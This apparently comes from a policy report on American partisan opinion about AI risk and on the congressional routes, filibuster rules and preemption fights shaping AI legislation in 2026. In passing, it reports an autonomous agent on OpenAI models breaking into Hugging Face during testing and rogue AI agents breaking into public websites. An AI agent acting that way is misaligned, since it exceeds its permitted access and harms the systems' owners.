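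The timing only partly fits party influence. Republican concern began falling between 2023 and 2024, while Joe Biden was president, so Trump's policies in office cannot have started the decline. Democratic concern began rising after 2024. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told NOTUS that technology companies had visibly tied themselves to the Trump administration, by attending the inauguration, for instance, which made them easy enemies for Democrats. Democrats may have been reacting to Trump's allies more than following their own leaders, who had no single position on AI.

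### Trump's "hoax" posts

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, drew news coverage to the danger of AI. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development, and Altman and Musk backed him. Trump answered on September 14 on Truth Social, his social media site, giving his voters an unusually blunt cue.

The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue* quotes two of the posts, one in which Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the idea of AI destroying the world was wilder than "the Global Warming Scam", and another in which he blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes a third post from the same day, in which Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had called for rules that would bankrupt them. On September 19 he repeated the charge and promised an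 "AI Force" and an AI "czar".

Trump told Republicans his view and said the opposite view belonged to Democrats, which is close to an ideal cue for researchers to study. If party cues shape opinion on AI as they do in experiments, Republicans' concern about AI should have fallen afterwards.

Most of the fall in Republican worry about the pace of AI came before Trump's posts. According to YouGov (2026), 66% of Republicans said around the end of May that AI was advancing too quickly. That share was down to 56% when YouGov asked again in July, two months before the posts. In late September, after the posts, 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

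| Share saying AI is moving too fast | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, late May to June 1 | 71% | 66% |
| YouGov, July | 68% | 56% |
| *Trump's posts, September 14* | | |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 76% | 54% |

The remaining two points are too small a change to be meaningful. A national poll typically includes about 400 Republicans, so the margin of error is about 5 points for that group and about 7 for the change between two such polls. Different companies also ran the polls and worded the questions differently. The eight-point rise among Democrats is harder to dismiss, but the same problems apply, and Coxon, Amodei and Trump could each have caused it.

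Question wording can easily affect poll results more than the posts did, if they had any effect. YouGov ran two surveys that week. CBS News, which commissioned the one on September 16–18, concluded that views on AI do not closely follow party lines. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in the other, on September 18–21, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". The most likely reason for the difference is that the first survey mostly asked what people wanted done, and the second asked how strongly they felt.

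A poll taken while Trump was posting shows that the parties differed little at the outset. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for Politico on September 13–15. Public First is a London research firm that shares its name with the American campaign network. It sorted people by their 2024 vote. On the right, 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the same share as on the left. A further 17% on the right and 26% on the left saw a significant risk. On the right, 44% supported a pause in development and 40% opposed it, compared with 58% and 28% on the left. People who answered on the 13th did so before the posts, but those who answered on the 15th might have read them.

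### Approving of Trump but unsure about his AI policy

The *Trump and AI* survey began the day after the posts. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's handling of his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. This gap does not amount to a revolt.

| Republican likely voters, September 15–16 | Approve | Disapprove | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's handling of his job | 77% | 23% | 0% |
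| Trump's handling of AI policy | 40% | 18% | 42% |

Fewer Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy than of his presidency, but slightly fewer also disapproved, because more answered "not sure". Among Republicans who had an opinion of the AI policy, 69% approved, not far below his overall rating. Those who were unsure are the ones further cues could still move, in either direction.

Many Republicans also seem not to have known Trump's position. A day or two after he had called the danger a hoax, 42% of Republicans said he puts innovation first and 28% said he puts safety first. Since 73% of Republicans put safety first, some probably assumed that the president agreed with them. Others may not have heard about his posts, so the posts could not have influenced them. AI is still a minor subject for most voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports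 a June survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues.

Many Republicans and Democrats are also reluctant to trust their own party on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each said that their own party was better able to handle AI, and about three in ten of each said that neither was. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 33% of registered voters told NBC News in March that both parties were inadequate on AI. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that even when an April poll pressed voters to choose a party, 13% of Republicans picked the Democrats.

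### What the comparison cannot settle

Even polls by the same pollster, asking the same question a week before and a week after Trump's posts, would not isolate the posts' effect, because warnings from company heads reached people in the same few days. If the warnings had raised concern among Republicans by six points and the posts had lowered it by six, the polls would show no change even though both had affected opinion.

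Trump's message was also inconsistent over the year, and Republicans who wanted to follow him could have drawn quite different conclusions in May and September. In May his officials announced that he was considering government tests of advanced models before release, and in June he signed an order that added some oversight of AI companies. After the posts he met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

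ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) suggests how the May version of the cue might have affected Republican voters. Pollsters for ARI, an advocacy group, told 750 of them that Trump was considering the testing plan and asked whether they supported it. 77% did and 13% did not, which is high support for a new power over private companies. But every respondent heard Trump's name, so the poll cannot separate support for testing from support for him.

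Trump's standing also changed, as his approval among Republicans and people who lean Republican fell from 84% in early 2025 to 69% in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026). A less popular leader presumably sways fewer people. Who identifies as Republican may also have changed. If voters who fear AI stop calling themselves Republicans, concern among the remaining Republicans drops without anyone changing their mind. The Danish surveys described earlier avoided this problem by interviewing the same people each time, which none of these American polls did.

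Researchers also cannot reconstruct the missing answers by asking AI models to play the part of voters. When Pew tried this with Trump's approval rating, 88% of simulated Republicans approved of him in both January and April, while approval among real Republicans fell from 72% to 69%.

The polls are consistent with a small effect on Republican voters or none. A large, immediate effect seems unlikely, since weeks later majorities of Republicans still wanted stricter regulation and thought AI was moving too fast. But Carmines and Stimson found that voters took years to follow Congress on race, and two weeks of polling cannot rule out a similarly slow effect on AI.

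### When a president takes up an issue

Legislators pay closer attention to a president than voters do, and have more to lose by opposing him. Frances Lee's work on the Senate is the best evidence of what happens when a president takes up an issue. Her main difficulty was that presidents don't choose their issues at random. They may prefer subjects that already divide the parties, such as taxes, in which case votes on their agenda would be more partisan even if presidents had no influence on senators.

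Suppose, for example, that the Senate holds 200 votes, half on taxes and half on scientific research, and that the president champions 80 of the tax bills and 20 of the research bills.

| Share of votes that split the parties (invented) | President championed the bill | President did not |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 70% | 60% |
| Research | 35% | 20% |
| All votes | 63% | 28% |

The overall difference is 35 points, but most of it comes from his preference for tax bills. Within each subject, his involvement adds only 10 or 15 points, so a fair test has to compare votes on similar subjects.

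Lee made that comparison in *Dividers, not uniters*, her study of Senate votes between 1981 and 2004, under four presidents, three of them Republicans. She controlled for the content of each issue and other influences on party voting, and analysed ideologically divisive issues separately. Even then, the parties were further apart on the president's items. In her later book, Lee estimated the chances of different patterns of partisan voting with a multinomial logit, a statistical model for outcomes with more than two categories. She also tested the reverse explanation, that a party split on a topic makes presidents more likely to take it up.

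Her design's main strength here is that it separates the president's involvement from the subject matter, but it cannot rule out every alternative. A president may champion the most contentious bills within a subject, such as a tax bill that is already in dispute, and broad controls for content would not account for that.

Her result needs some care when applied to AI, because the presidents she studied were mostly trying to pass something, while Trump on September 14 was telling people that nothing needed to be done. But members of his party have a similar incentive. Once he had called the danger a Democratic hoax, a Republican who voted for a safety bill would be contradicting him in public, and a Democrat who helped pass one would be helping to defeat him. Both considerations push the parties apart, whatever the bill contains.

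The NOTUS database predates Trump's posts by three months, so the posts cannot have caused the division it records. Members' behaviour just after the posts was mixed. Solender reported on September 15 that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems, and that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting a kill-switch bill with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said that data centre companies had dug their own grave. But House Speaker Mike Johnson had told CNN the day before the posts that Congress should not "smother American innovation", and he signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week recess.

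Republican donors were unhappy too, The Daily Beast reported, citing Politico. One feared that AI "might kill vulnerable Republicans this year". Another thought that data centres were the only AI issue voters cared about, and that the real problem was fuel prices and the war in Iran. So Republicans who sided with Trump in September were not simply following their donors or their voters, most of whom wanted stricter rules.

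## Routes to a cross-party vote in Congress

In the autumn of 2026, most voters in both parties wanted stricter rules on AI, and members of both parties had written bills to create them. By early December none of the bills on frontier models had become law, and several were still waiting for a first vote in committee. Even a bill with enough supporters to pass needs someone with power over the schedule to give it a vote, and the majority party holds most of that power.

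### Who decides what gets a vote

A new bill goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Members introduce well over 10,000 bills in each two-year Congress and enact a few hundred. Most of the rest never get a markup.

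A bill that leaves committee still needs time on the floor. In the House, the Speaker and the majority leader set the schedule. The Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the 13 seats, writes the terms of debate for each major bill, including which amendments members may offer. In the Senate, the majority leader has the right by custom to speak first and uses it to choose which bill comes up next.

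Majority-party leaders can keep a bill off the floor even when most members would vote for it. Suppose the House has 220 Republicans and 215 Democrats, and that 60 Republicans and 200 Democrats support an AI testing bill. It would pass 260 to 175. But the other 160 Republicans oppose it, and the Speaker owes his job to his party's members. If he allowed a vote, he would hand the Democrats a victory and anger nearly three-quarters of his own members. Journalists use the term "Hastert rule", after Dennis Hastert, the Republican Speaker from 1999 to 2007, for the practice of refusing votes on bills that most of the majority party opposes. The rule is informal, and Speakers sometimes break it.

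Unfinished bills also lapse when a Congress ends, and the present one ends on January 3, 2027. The weeks between the election and that date are the lame duck session. Evans (2026), in *Ohio's US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in Washington*, gives the Senate's planned last day as December 18 and lists what senators hoped to finish first: government funding that expires on December 11, a farm bill, the annual defence bill, a college sports bill and the confirmation of as many judges as possible. An AI bill would have to displace one of these.

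### What the laws that pass have in common

The best evidence on how bills get through this system comes from James Curry and Frances Lee's *Non-Party Government* (2019), which examined the votes on every law enacted from 1973 to 2016. The coalitions behind recent laws were nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s. Landmark laws, examined separately, also typically had substantial support from both parties.

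Curry and Lee then tracked each majority party's stated priorities from 1985 onwards. Recent majorities, which are more united and have stronger leaders, failed on somewhat more of their priorities than the looser majorities of the 1980s and 1990s. When a majority did succeed, it usually had the support of most of the minority party in at least one chamber and the endorsement of at least one of the minority's top leaders. A Republican leader's support may therefore do more to get an AI law through a Democratic Congress than the support of a few moderates.

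The evidence is a limited guide to strategy because it describes bills that passed. Leaders mostly bring up bills they expect to pass, and members of the minority often vote for a bill after bargaining away the parts they disliked. A member who votes for a large package counts as a supporter of everything in it. An AI bill that passed with both parties' votes might be much weaker than the version its sponsors introduced.

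### Sixty votes in the Senate

Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes for cloture in the Senate, so 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support. Opponents once had to keep talking to hold up a bill, but now they only need to object, as Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*.

Cloture is also slow. After the majority leader files the motion, senators wait two days to vote on it, and opponents can then use up to 30 more hours. They can often force this process twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. Even a bill with 90 supporters can take up a week that the leader could have spent confirming judges.

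Republicans hold 53 Senate seats until the new Congress, or perhaps until mid-December. The Ohio Republican Jon Husted's term ends on December 15, and Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who beat him, can take the seat then if the Senate is still meeting. If it has already gone home, Brown will have to wait until January 3, according to *Answering your questions* (Brown, 2026). In the new Congress, Democrats will have 56 seats, including two senators who only caucus with them, according to *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026). To reach 60 votes, a united Republican party would need seven votes from the other side now, and a united Democratic party would need four in the new Congress.

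| Period | Republicans–Democrats | United Republicans need | United Democrats need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until December 15 | 53–47 | 7 Democrats | 13 Republicans |
| If Brown takes office early | 52–48 | 8 Democrats | 12 Republicans |
| From January 3 | 44–56 | 16 Democrats | 4 Republicans |

The New Republic's *Why I’m Nervous as Hell*, an opinion article, predicts that Democrats will almost never get the four Republican votes needed to reach 60 in the Senate. It argues that three Republicans might safely vote with them, but whoever supplied the 60th vote would face a well-financed challenger in the next primary. Democrats may need a fifth Republican, because they cannot rely on John Fetterman of Pennsylvania.

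That argument is convincing if Republicans cross over one at a time. If 15 cross together, no single senator casts the deciding 60th vote, and a challenger would have to explain why one of the 15 deserved to lose. This may partly explain why Curry and Lee find so many large majorities and so few narrow ones.

The permitting bill that the Senate advanced by 73 to 25 in November fits this pattern. Trump signed what appears to be the same bill on December 3 (Neenan 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Republicans got faster approvals and shorter deadlines for legal challenges. Democrats who worried about household bills got a rule that new data centres must either plan to pay for their extra electricity or build their own supply. Some Democrats thought the environmental harm would be too great. Trump, who rarely works with the other party, thanked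 two Democratic senators by name and said that "bipartisan" might be the most important word to describe the bill.

Some Democrats would prefer to abolish the filibuster, which 51 senators can do by setting a new precedent, a step known as the nuclear option. The progressive group Indivisible wants them to do it on the first day of the new Congress, according to News' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026). Chris Van Hollen also wants to abolish the filibuster, but he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader on December 1 to Chuck Schumer, who has not committed either way.

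Ending the filibuster would probably do little for AI legislation before 2029. Trump could veto whatever passed, and an override takes 67 senators. A bill he was willing to sign would usually get four Republican votes anyway. With 51 votes, Democrats could send him an AI bill and make him reject it publicly, but that would give each party a clearer position to defend.

### Two Senate bills that never reached a vote

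In early September, the most promising frontier AI bill in Congress had the sponsors one would choose based on Curry and Lee's work. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was writing it with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader. Cruz could give it a markup and Thune floor time. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that people involved said it was the only bill with a chance before 2027 and might appear within a week. The companies were already commenting on a draft.

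Cruz described the aim narrowly, as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes the main mechanism under discussion as a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a duty sets a general standard and leaves the details for later, which can help negotiators who disagree about specific tests. It also gives the secretary a lot of discretion, so senators' views of it may depend on who holds the office.

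The talks ran into trouble almost at once, which Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, attributed to differences over how far the bill should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), for *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. In November he spoke of finding common ground in the next Congress, and on December 4 AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could go into a final law.

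The bill had the support of the people who control the schedule, but it stopped before any procedural vote because the lawmakers writing it could not agree on the text. Gold reported their disagreements on September 11, three days before Trump called the danger a hoax. Trump's posts may still have made a deal harder to revive. Democrats also faced pressure from the left. Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities), and a Democrat who settled for a narrow duty of care would have had to defend it against that alternative.

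Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 in September 2025, but neither senator controls when Congress votes on it. The bill would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems, and developers would have to take part before releasing them. In mid-September 2026 the senators wrote to the leaders of Congress asking for a vote, and argued that swarms of rogue AI agents breaking into public websites had removed any doubt about the threat. Solender quotes them as saying that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

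A letter puts little pressure on a majority leader. By early December the leaders had not scheduled the bill, which will lapse in January unless Congress acts in the last days of the session. Hawley and Blumenthal could have asked the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote, but a single senator's objection would have blocked the request.

### Bills that hardly anyone opposes

The Senate handles most uncontroversial business by unanimous consent. A leader's staff ask every office whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the bill can pass in seconds. The House has a similar route called suspension of the rules. Members debate a bill for 40 minutes, cannot amend it on the floor, and pass it if two-thirds of those voting agree. Suspension avoids the Rules Committee, but the Speaker still chooses which bills take this route.

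The Take It Down Act passed by both routes. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Its main sponsors were Cruz and Klobuchar, who later failed to agree on frontier models. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April. Trump signed it in May.

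The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill in December 2024, also by unanimous consent, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In 2025 the bill had more time and a prominent Republican advocate, Melania Trump, who campaigned for it at the Capitol. Her support made it much easier for Republicans to back new duties on technology companies, and few Democrats would let it turn them against a bill to protect victims of sexual abuse.

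Hardly any of this applies to frontier AI. The Take It Down Act had identifiable victims, including teenagers who came to Washington, and its duties cost AI developers almost nothing. A law that let officials stop a company's most profitable model would have determined opponents, who would need only one senator to object to block unanimous consent. Suspension of the rules in the House can succeed despite some opposition, but it will take 290 votes if every member of the new House votes. Democrats have at least 259 seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so they would need up to 31 Republicans. But a Democratic Speaker will be able to pass most bills with 218 votes under an ordinary rule, and will have less reason to seek Republican votes.

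### Going around the Speaker

If the Speaker will not schedule a vote on a bill, House members can use a discharge petition. Members can sign the petition once the bill has been in committee for 30 legislative days (days on which the House meets). If 218 members sign, a majority of the whole House, the sponsors can force a vote after seven more legislative days.

The names on a discharge petition are public, so a member of the majority party who signs is openly defying the Speaker. The petition for the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which required the Justice Department to release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, reached the required 218 signatures in November 2025, only four of them from Republicans. The House passed the bill days later by 427 to 1, with the support of over 200 Republicans who would not sign the petition. Trump's late decision to drop his opposition partly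 explains their support, but it was also much easier to back the bill in a vote that was going to happen anyway than to help force that vote.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is the sort of bill that might benefit from a petition. Ted Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced it on July 23. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out the details:

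- The duty would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.
- Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.
- The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.
- Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

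The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As written, the bill might not have covered that breach, which began in a structured test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill exempts incidents in testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. Lieu could fix this if the bill got a markup.

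In early December the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. The committee's chair had not advanced it, and Speaker Mike Johnson had shown no interest in AI regulation. Lieu said Congress could pass it in the lame duck session, but a discharge petition would help little, because even if 218 members signed immediately, the seven-day wait would use up most of the House's remaining days.

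Lieu's bill will have better prospects in the House from January, because his party will choose the new committee chairs and his colleagues elected him caucus chair in November, the fourth most powerful post among House Democrats. If the House passed the bill, it would go to the Senate, where Moran's sponsorship might matter more than Lieu's new post. If Democrats rewrite the bill without Moran, they could pass it in the House but lose the Republican sponsor who makes it credible to 44 Republican senators.

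### The defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than 50 years, which makes it the most reliable vehicle for measures that might not get their own vote. Each chamber normally writes its own version. Senior members then negotiate a final text, and both chambers vote on the whole package. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed a version of the 2027 bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one.

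Adding an unrelated measure at this stage generally requires approval from the leaders of both parties in both chambers and from the committees that handle the subject. Any of them can stop it without giving a reason. In 2025 that happened to the Gain AI Act, a bill by the Indiana Republican Jim Banks that would have let American companies buy advanced AI chips before Chinese ones. Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, lobbied against it with the White House's support, and the negotiators dropped it.

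A year later, three stronger measures got through the same stage. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on December 3. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to countries such as China, much as it can with arms sales; the Chip Security Act would require manufacturers to track where their chips are; and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chip-making equipment.

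The main change was in the reputation of the bills' strongest opponent. On December 1 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Johnson and his Democratic counterpart, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip limits to the bill. The Business Times points out that Republican leaders had an incentive to set their own terms before Democrats took over in January.

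As of December 4, the three bills still needed votes in both chambers and Trump's signature. Trump had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, so a veto was conceivable. But a defence bill is hard to stop with a veto. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him with more than two-thirds of each chamber, its only override of his first term.

These measures restrict who may buy chips and put no duties on the developers of frontier models, so they are not AI safety legislation. But they suggest how such legislation could pass. Requirements to test models for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would fit a defence bill well, and members of both parties already treat that bill as something they must support. However, a few negotiators decide its contents in private, and one chair can remove a measure that most members want. When a measure does pass, voters cannot tell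 what a member thinks about AI from a vote on a package of thousands of pages.

### Budget bills

Budget reconciliation is a procedure for bills on spending and taxes. Senate debate on these bills has a time limit, so they cannot be filibustered and 51 votes are enough to pass them. The majority party mostly uses reconciliation to pass its own programme without the other side, as Republicans did with the 2025 tax law. Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, has urged her party to use it for some of its priorities in the next Congress, according to A News.

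The Byrd rule strictly limits what the procedure can do for AI safety. Any senator can challenge a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its purpose, and keeping it in the bill then takes 60 votes. Money for a government AI testing centre would probably survive, and a tax on large developers might. A duty to report incidents or hire auditors probably would not. Trump could also veto the bill.

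Reconciliation gives senators a rare chance to force votes on subjects that the majority leader would otherwise keep off the floor. Before the final vote, they can offer amendments one after another in a long session called a vote-a-rama. In one such session in July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws. A similar amendment on testing could show which Republicans support it, even if it failed under the Byrd rule. But members offer most of these amendments to put their opposition to the other party on record, so colleagues tend to treat them as traps.

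### Task forces and select committees

When leaders want cooperation on a subject that crosses many committees, they sometimes create a bipartisan panel. Johnson and Jeffries set up the House AI task force in February 2024, with equal numbers from each party, Jay Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair. Its members agreed on a long list of recommendations, but the panel could not send bills to the floor. It published its report in December 2024, just before that Congress ended, and any bills based on it had to start in the ordinary committees of the next Congress.

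Obernolte and Lieu did not introduce the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 earlier proposals, until April 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that it had not had a markup. Obernolte's bill to protect AI whistleblowers, which Lieu co-sponsors, had not had one either, though it had been with the Education and Workforce Committee since May 2025. The panel produced agreement but could not get a chair to schedule a vote. The personal ties outlasted the panel, since Obernolte went on to write the FRONTIER Act with another Democrat, Lori Trahan.

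The Senate tried something similar when Schumer was majority leader. He and a bipartisan working group held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with technology executives and other experts in 2023. Their 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and data privacy stalled despite support from both parties.

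Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that secrecy contributed to the failure of Schumer's group. Without public hearings, they write, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg had objected to the private format from the start, so they have some reason to see it as the cause. Public attention also makes compromise harder, because senators can make concessions in private that they would have to deny making on television. Negotiators of the defence bill work in secret every year and still produce a law, though they have a deadline and a text that must pass, which Schumer's group lacked.

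Panels that cannot move a bill themselves can still help when someone else does. The House select committee on China could not pass legislation either, but its Republican chair and senior Democrat jointly wrote the 2024 bill to force the sale of TikTok. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 50 votes to 0, and the House passed it under suspension of the rules by 352 to 65. It then stalled in the Senate until leaders attached a revised version to a foreign aid package. The sponsors needed four of the routes available in Congress and the support of leaders at each step.

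Several members now want a select committee on AI. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed one for the Senate in November, and Lieu has suggested a bipartisan one for the House. Cruz told AP that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", and two incoming Democratic chairs, Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders, did not endorse the idea. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a panel to protect their own jurisdictions. These Democrats mostly want AI legislation. If a new panel wrote a bill without their support, they would still decide whether it got a markup.

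Members have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran leads with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer. It had more than two dozen members by the end of November. The caucus is informal and, like the task force, cannot move a bill, but its members can explain a bill to doubtful colleagues before party leaders tell them how to vote. If an AI system causes a serious incident, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and brief the rest of Congress. Solender notes that crises have produced many of the recent cross-party laws, including a major infrastructure law after the pandemic and the first big gun safety law in decades. Members who already have a bill that both parties have worked on will be better placed to use the few weeks when leaders want something to pass.

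## Federal preemption and the parties' internal splits

Frontier AI bills written by members of both parties can still lose votes in both, usually because of preemption, which means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. Congress has passed no frontier AI law, but several states have. California's has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. Anyone drafting a federal bill has to decide what happens to these laws, and every approach so far has drawn opposition from part of each party.

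A federal rule can set a ceiling or a floor on state regulation. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. If Congress set a 15-day deadline as a ceiling, New York would lose its shorter one. If the deadline were a floor, New York would keep its own, and only states with slower deadlines would have to change. A moratorium goes further than a ceiling because it stops states from regulating and may not replace their rules with a federal one.

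Republican deregulators want a federal ceiling on state AI rules or a moratorium on them. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters in June 2026 that he wanted Congress to override "bad local policies" (Roll Call, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026). Other Republicans think the federal government should not stop states from governing themselves. Chip Roy, a staunchly conservative Texan, called preemption a "non-starter". Others want to protect particular state laws. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has campaigned for years on children's safety online, and her state passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of singers' voices.

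Some Democrats would accept a federal ceiling on state AI rules in return for strong federal duties on developers. Others note that the only binding rules on frontier developers are state laws, mostly from Democratic-run states, and don't want to give them up for a federal regulator who would answer to Trump.

The companies' case for one rulebook rests partly on the number of state AI bills and the projected savings from preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a trade association's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue, and it depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. Only a handful of the 131 laws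 concern frontier models, so most would remain if Congress overrode the frontier laws alone.

### How 99 senators came to vote against the moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their tax and spending bill, which passed the House by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no.

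In the Senate, Ted Cruz recast the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants so that it could count as a budget measure. Seventeen Republican governors asked the leaders of Congress to remove it. On June 29 Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt some laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exemptions covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and child-safety campaigners feared that companies would use those words to defeat the laws in court. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium.

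Senators voted 99 to 1 early on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it, and Cruz voted to remove his own proposal.

The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates how much Republican senators disliked preemption. Removal took a simple majority, so the 47 Democrats needed four Republicans. Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Susan Collins and Ron Johnson had all objected in public. After Blackburn's deal collapsed, the other Republicans could see that the moratorium would lose. Most of them probably switched because voting for it would have let opponents run advertisements accusing them of protecting technology companies from child-safety laws. Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, through the annual defence bill, and gave up in early December.

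### Pressure from the White House

Trump wanted the federal preemption of state AI laws that the Senate had refused. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes his November 2025 declaration that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

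A president cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down, for instance because it conflicts with federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the objections of Alan Butler, who runs EPIC. The group has contested each of the administration's moves, including a Federal Trade Commission proposal to declare that some state AI laws already conflict with federal regulation.

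Legal pressure on a state can still work without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. Before any court decided the cases, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies on notifying people and, according to Butler's group, drops many safety and testing requirements. Polis had doubted the original law since he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have hastened a retreat he already wanted.

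On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that would override most state regulation of AI. *Tech* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes its four themes as children, creators, censorship and communities that want to make their own decisions about data centres. These were largely the objections Republicans had raised, and the framework looks like an attempt to reunite the party after the 99 to 1 vote. It offered much less to Democrats, who wanted provisions on labour, privacy, transparency and consumers' right to seek redress, as well as a serious role for the states. Lieu thought his party should wait until after the midterms, when it would have more bargaining power.

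Even Blackburn, who had put Trump's name in the title of her AI bill that month, did not go as far as the White House on preemption. Under her draft, federal law would override a state law only where the two conflicted (Mondaq, *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, 2026).

### Audits in exchange for three years

The first serious attempt at a trade came on June 4, 2026, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan, who had long wanted more oversight, agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

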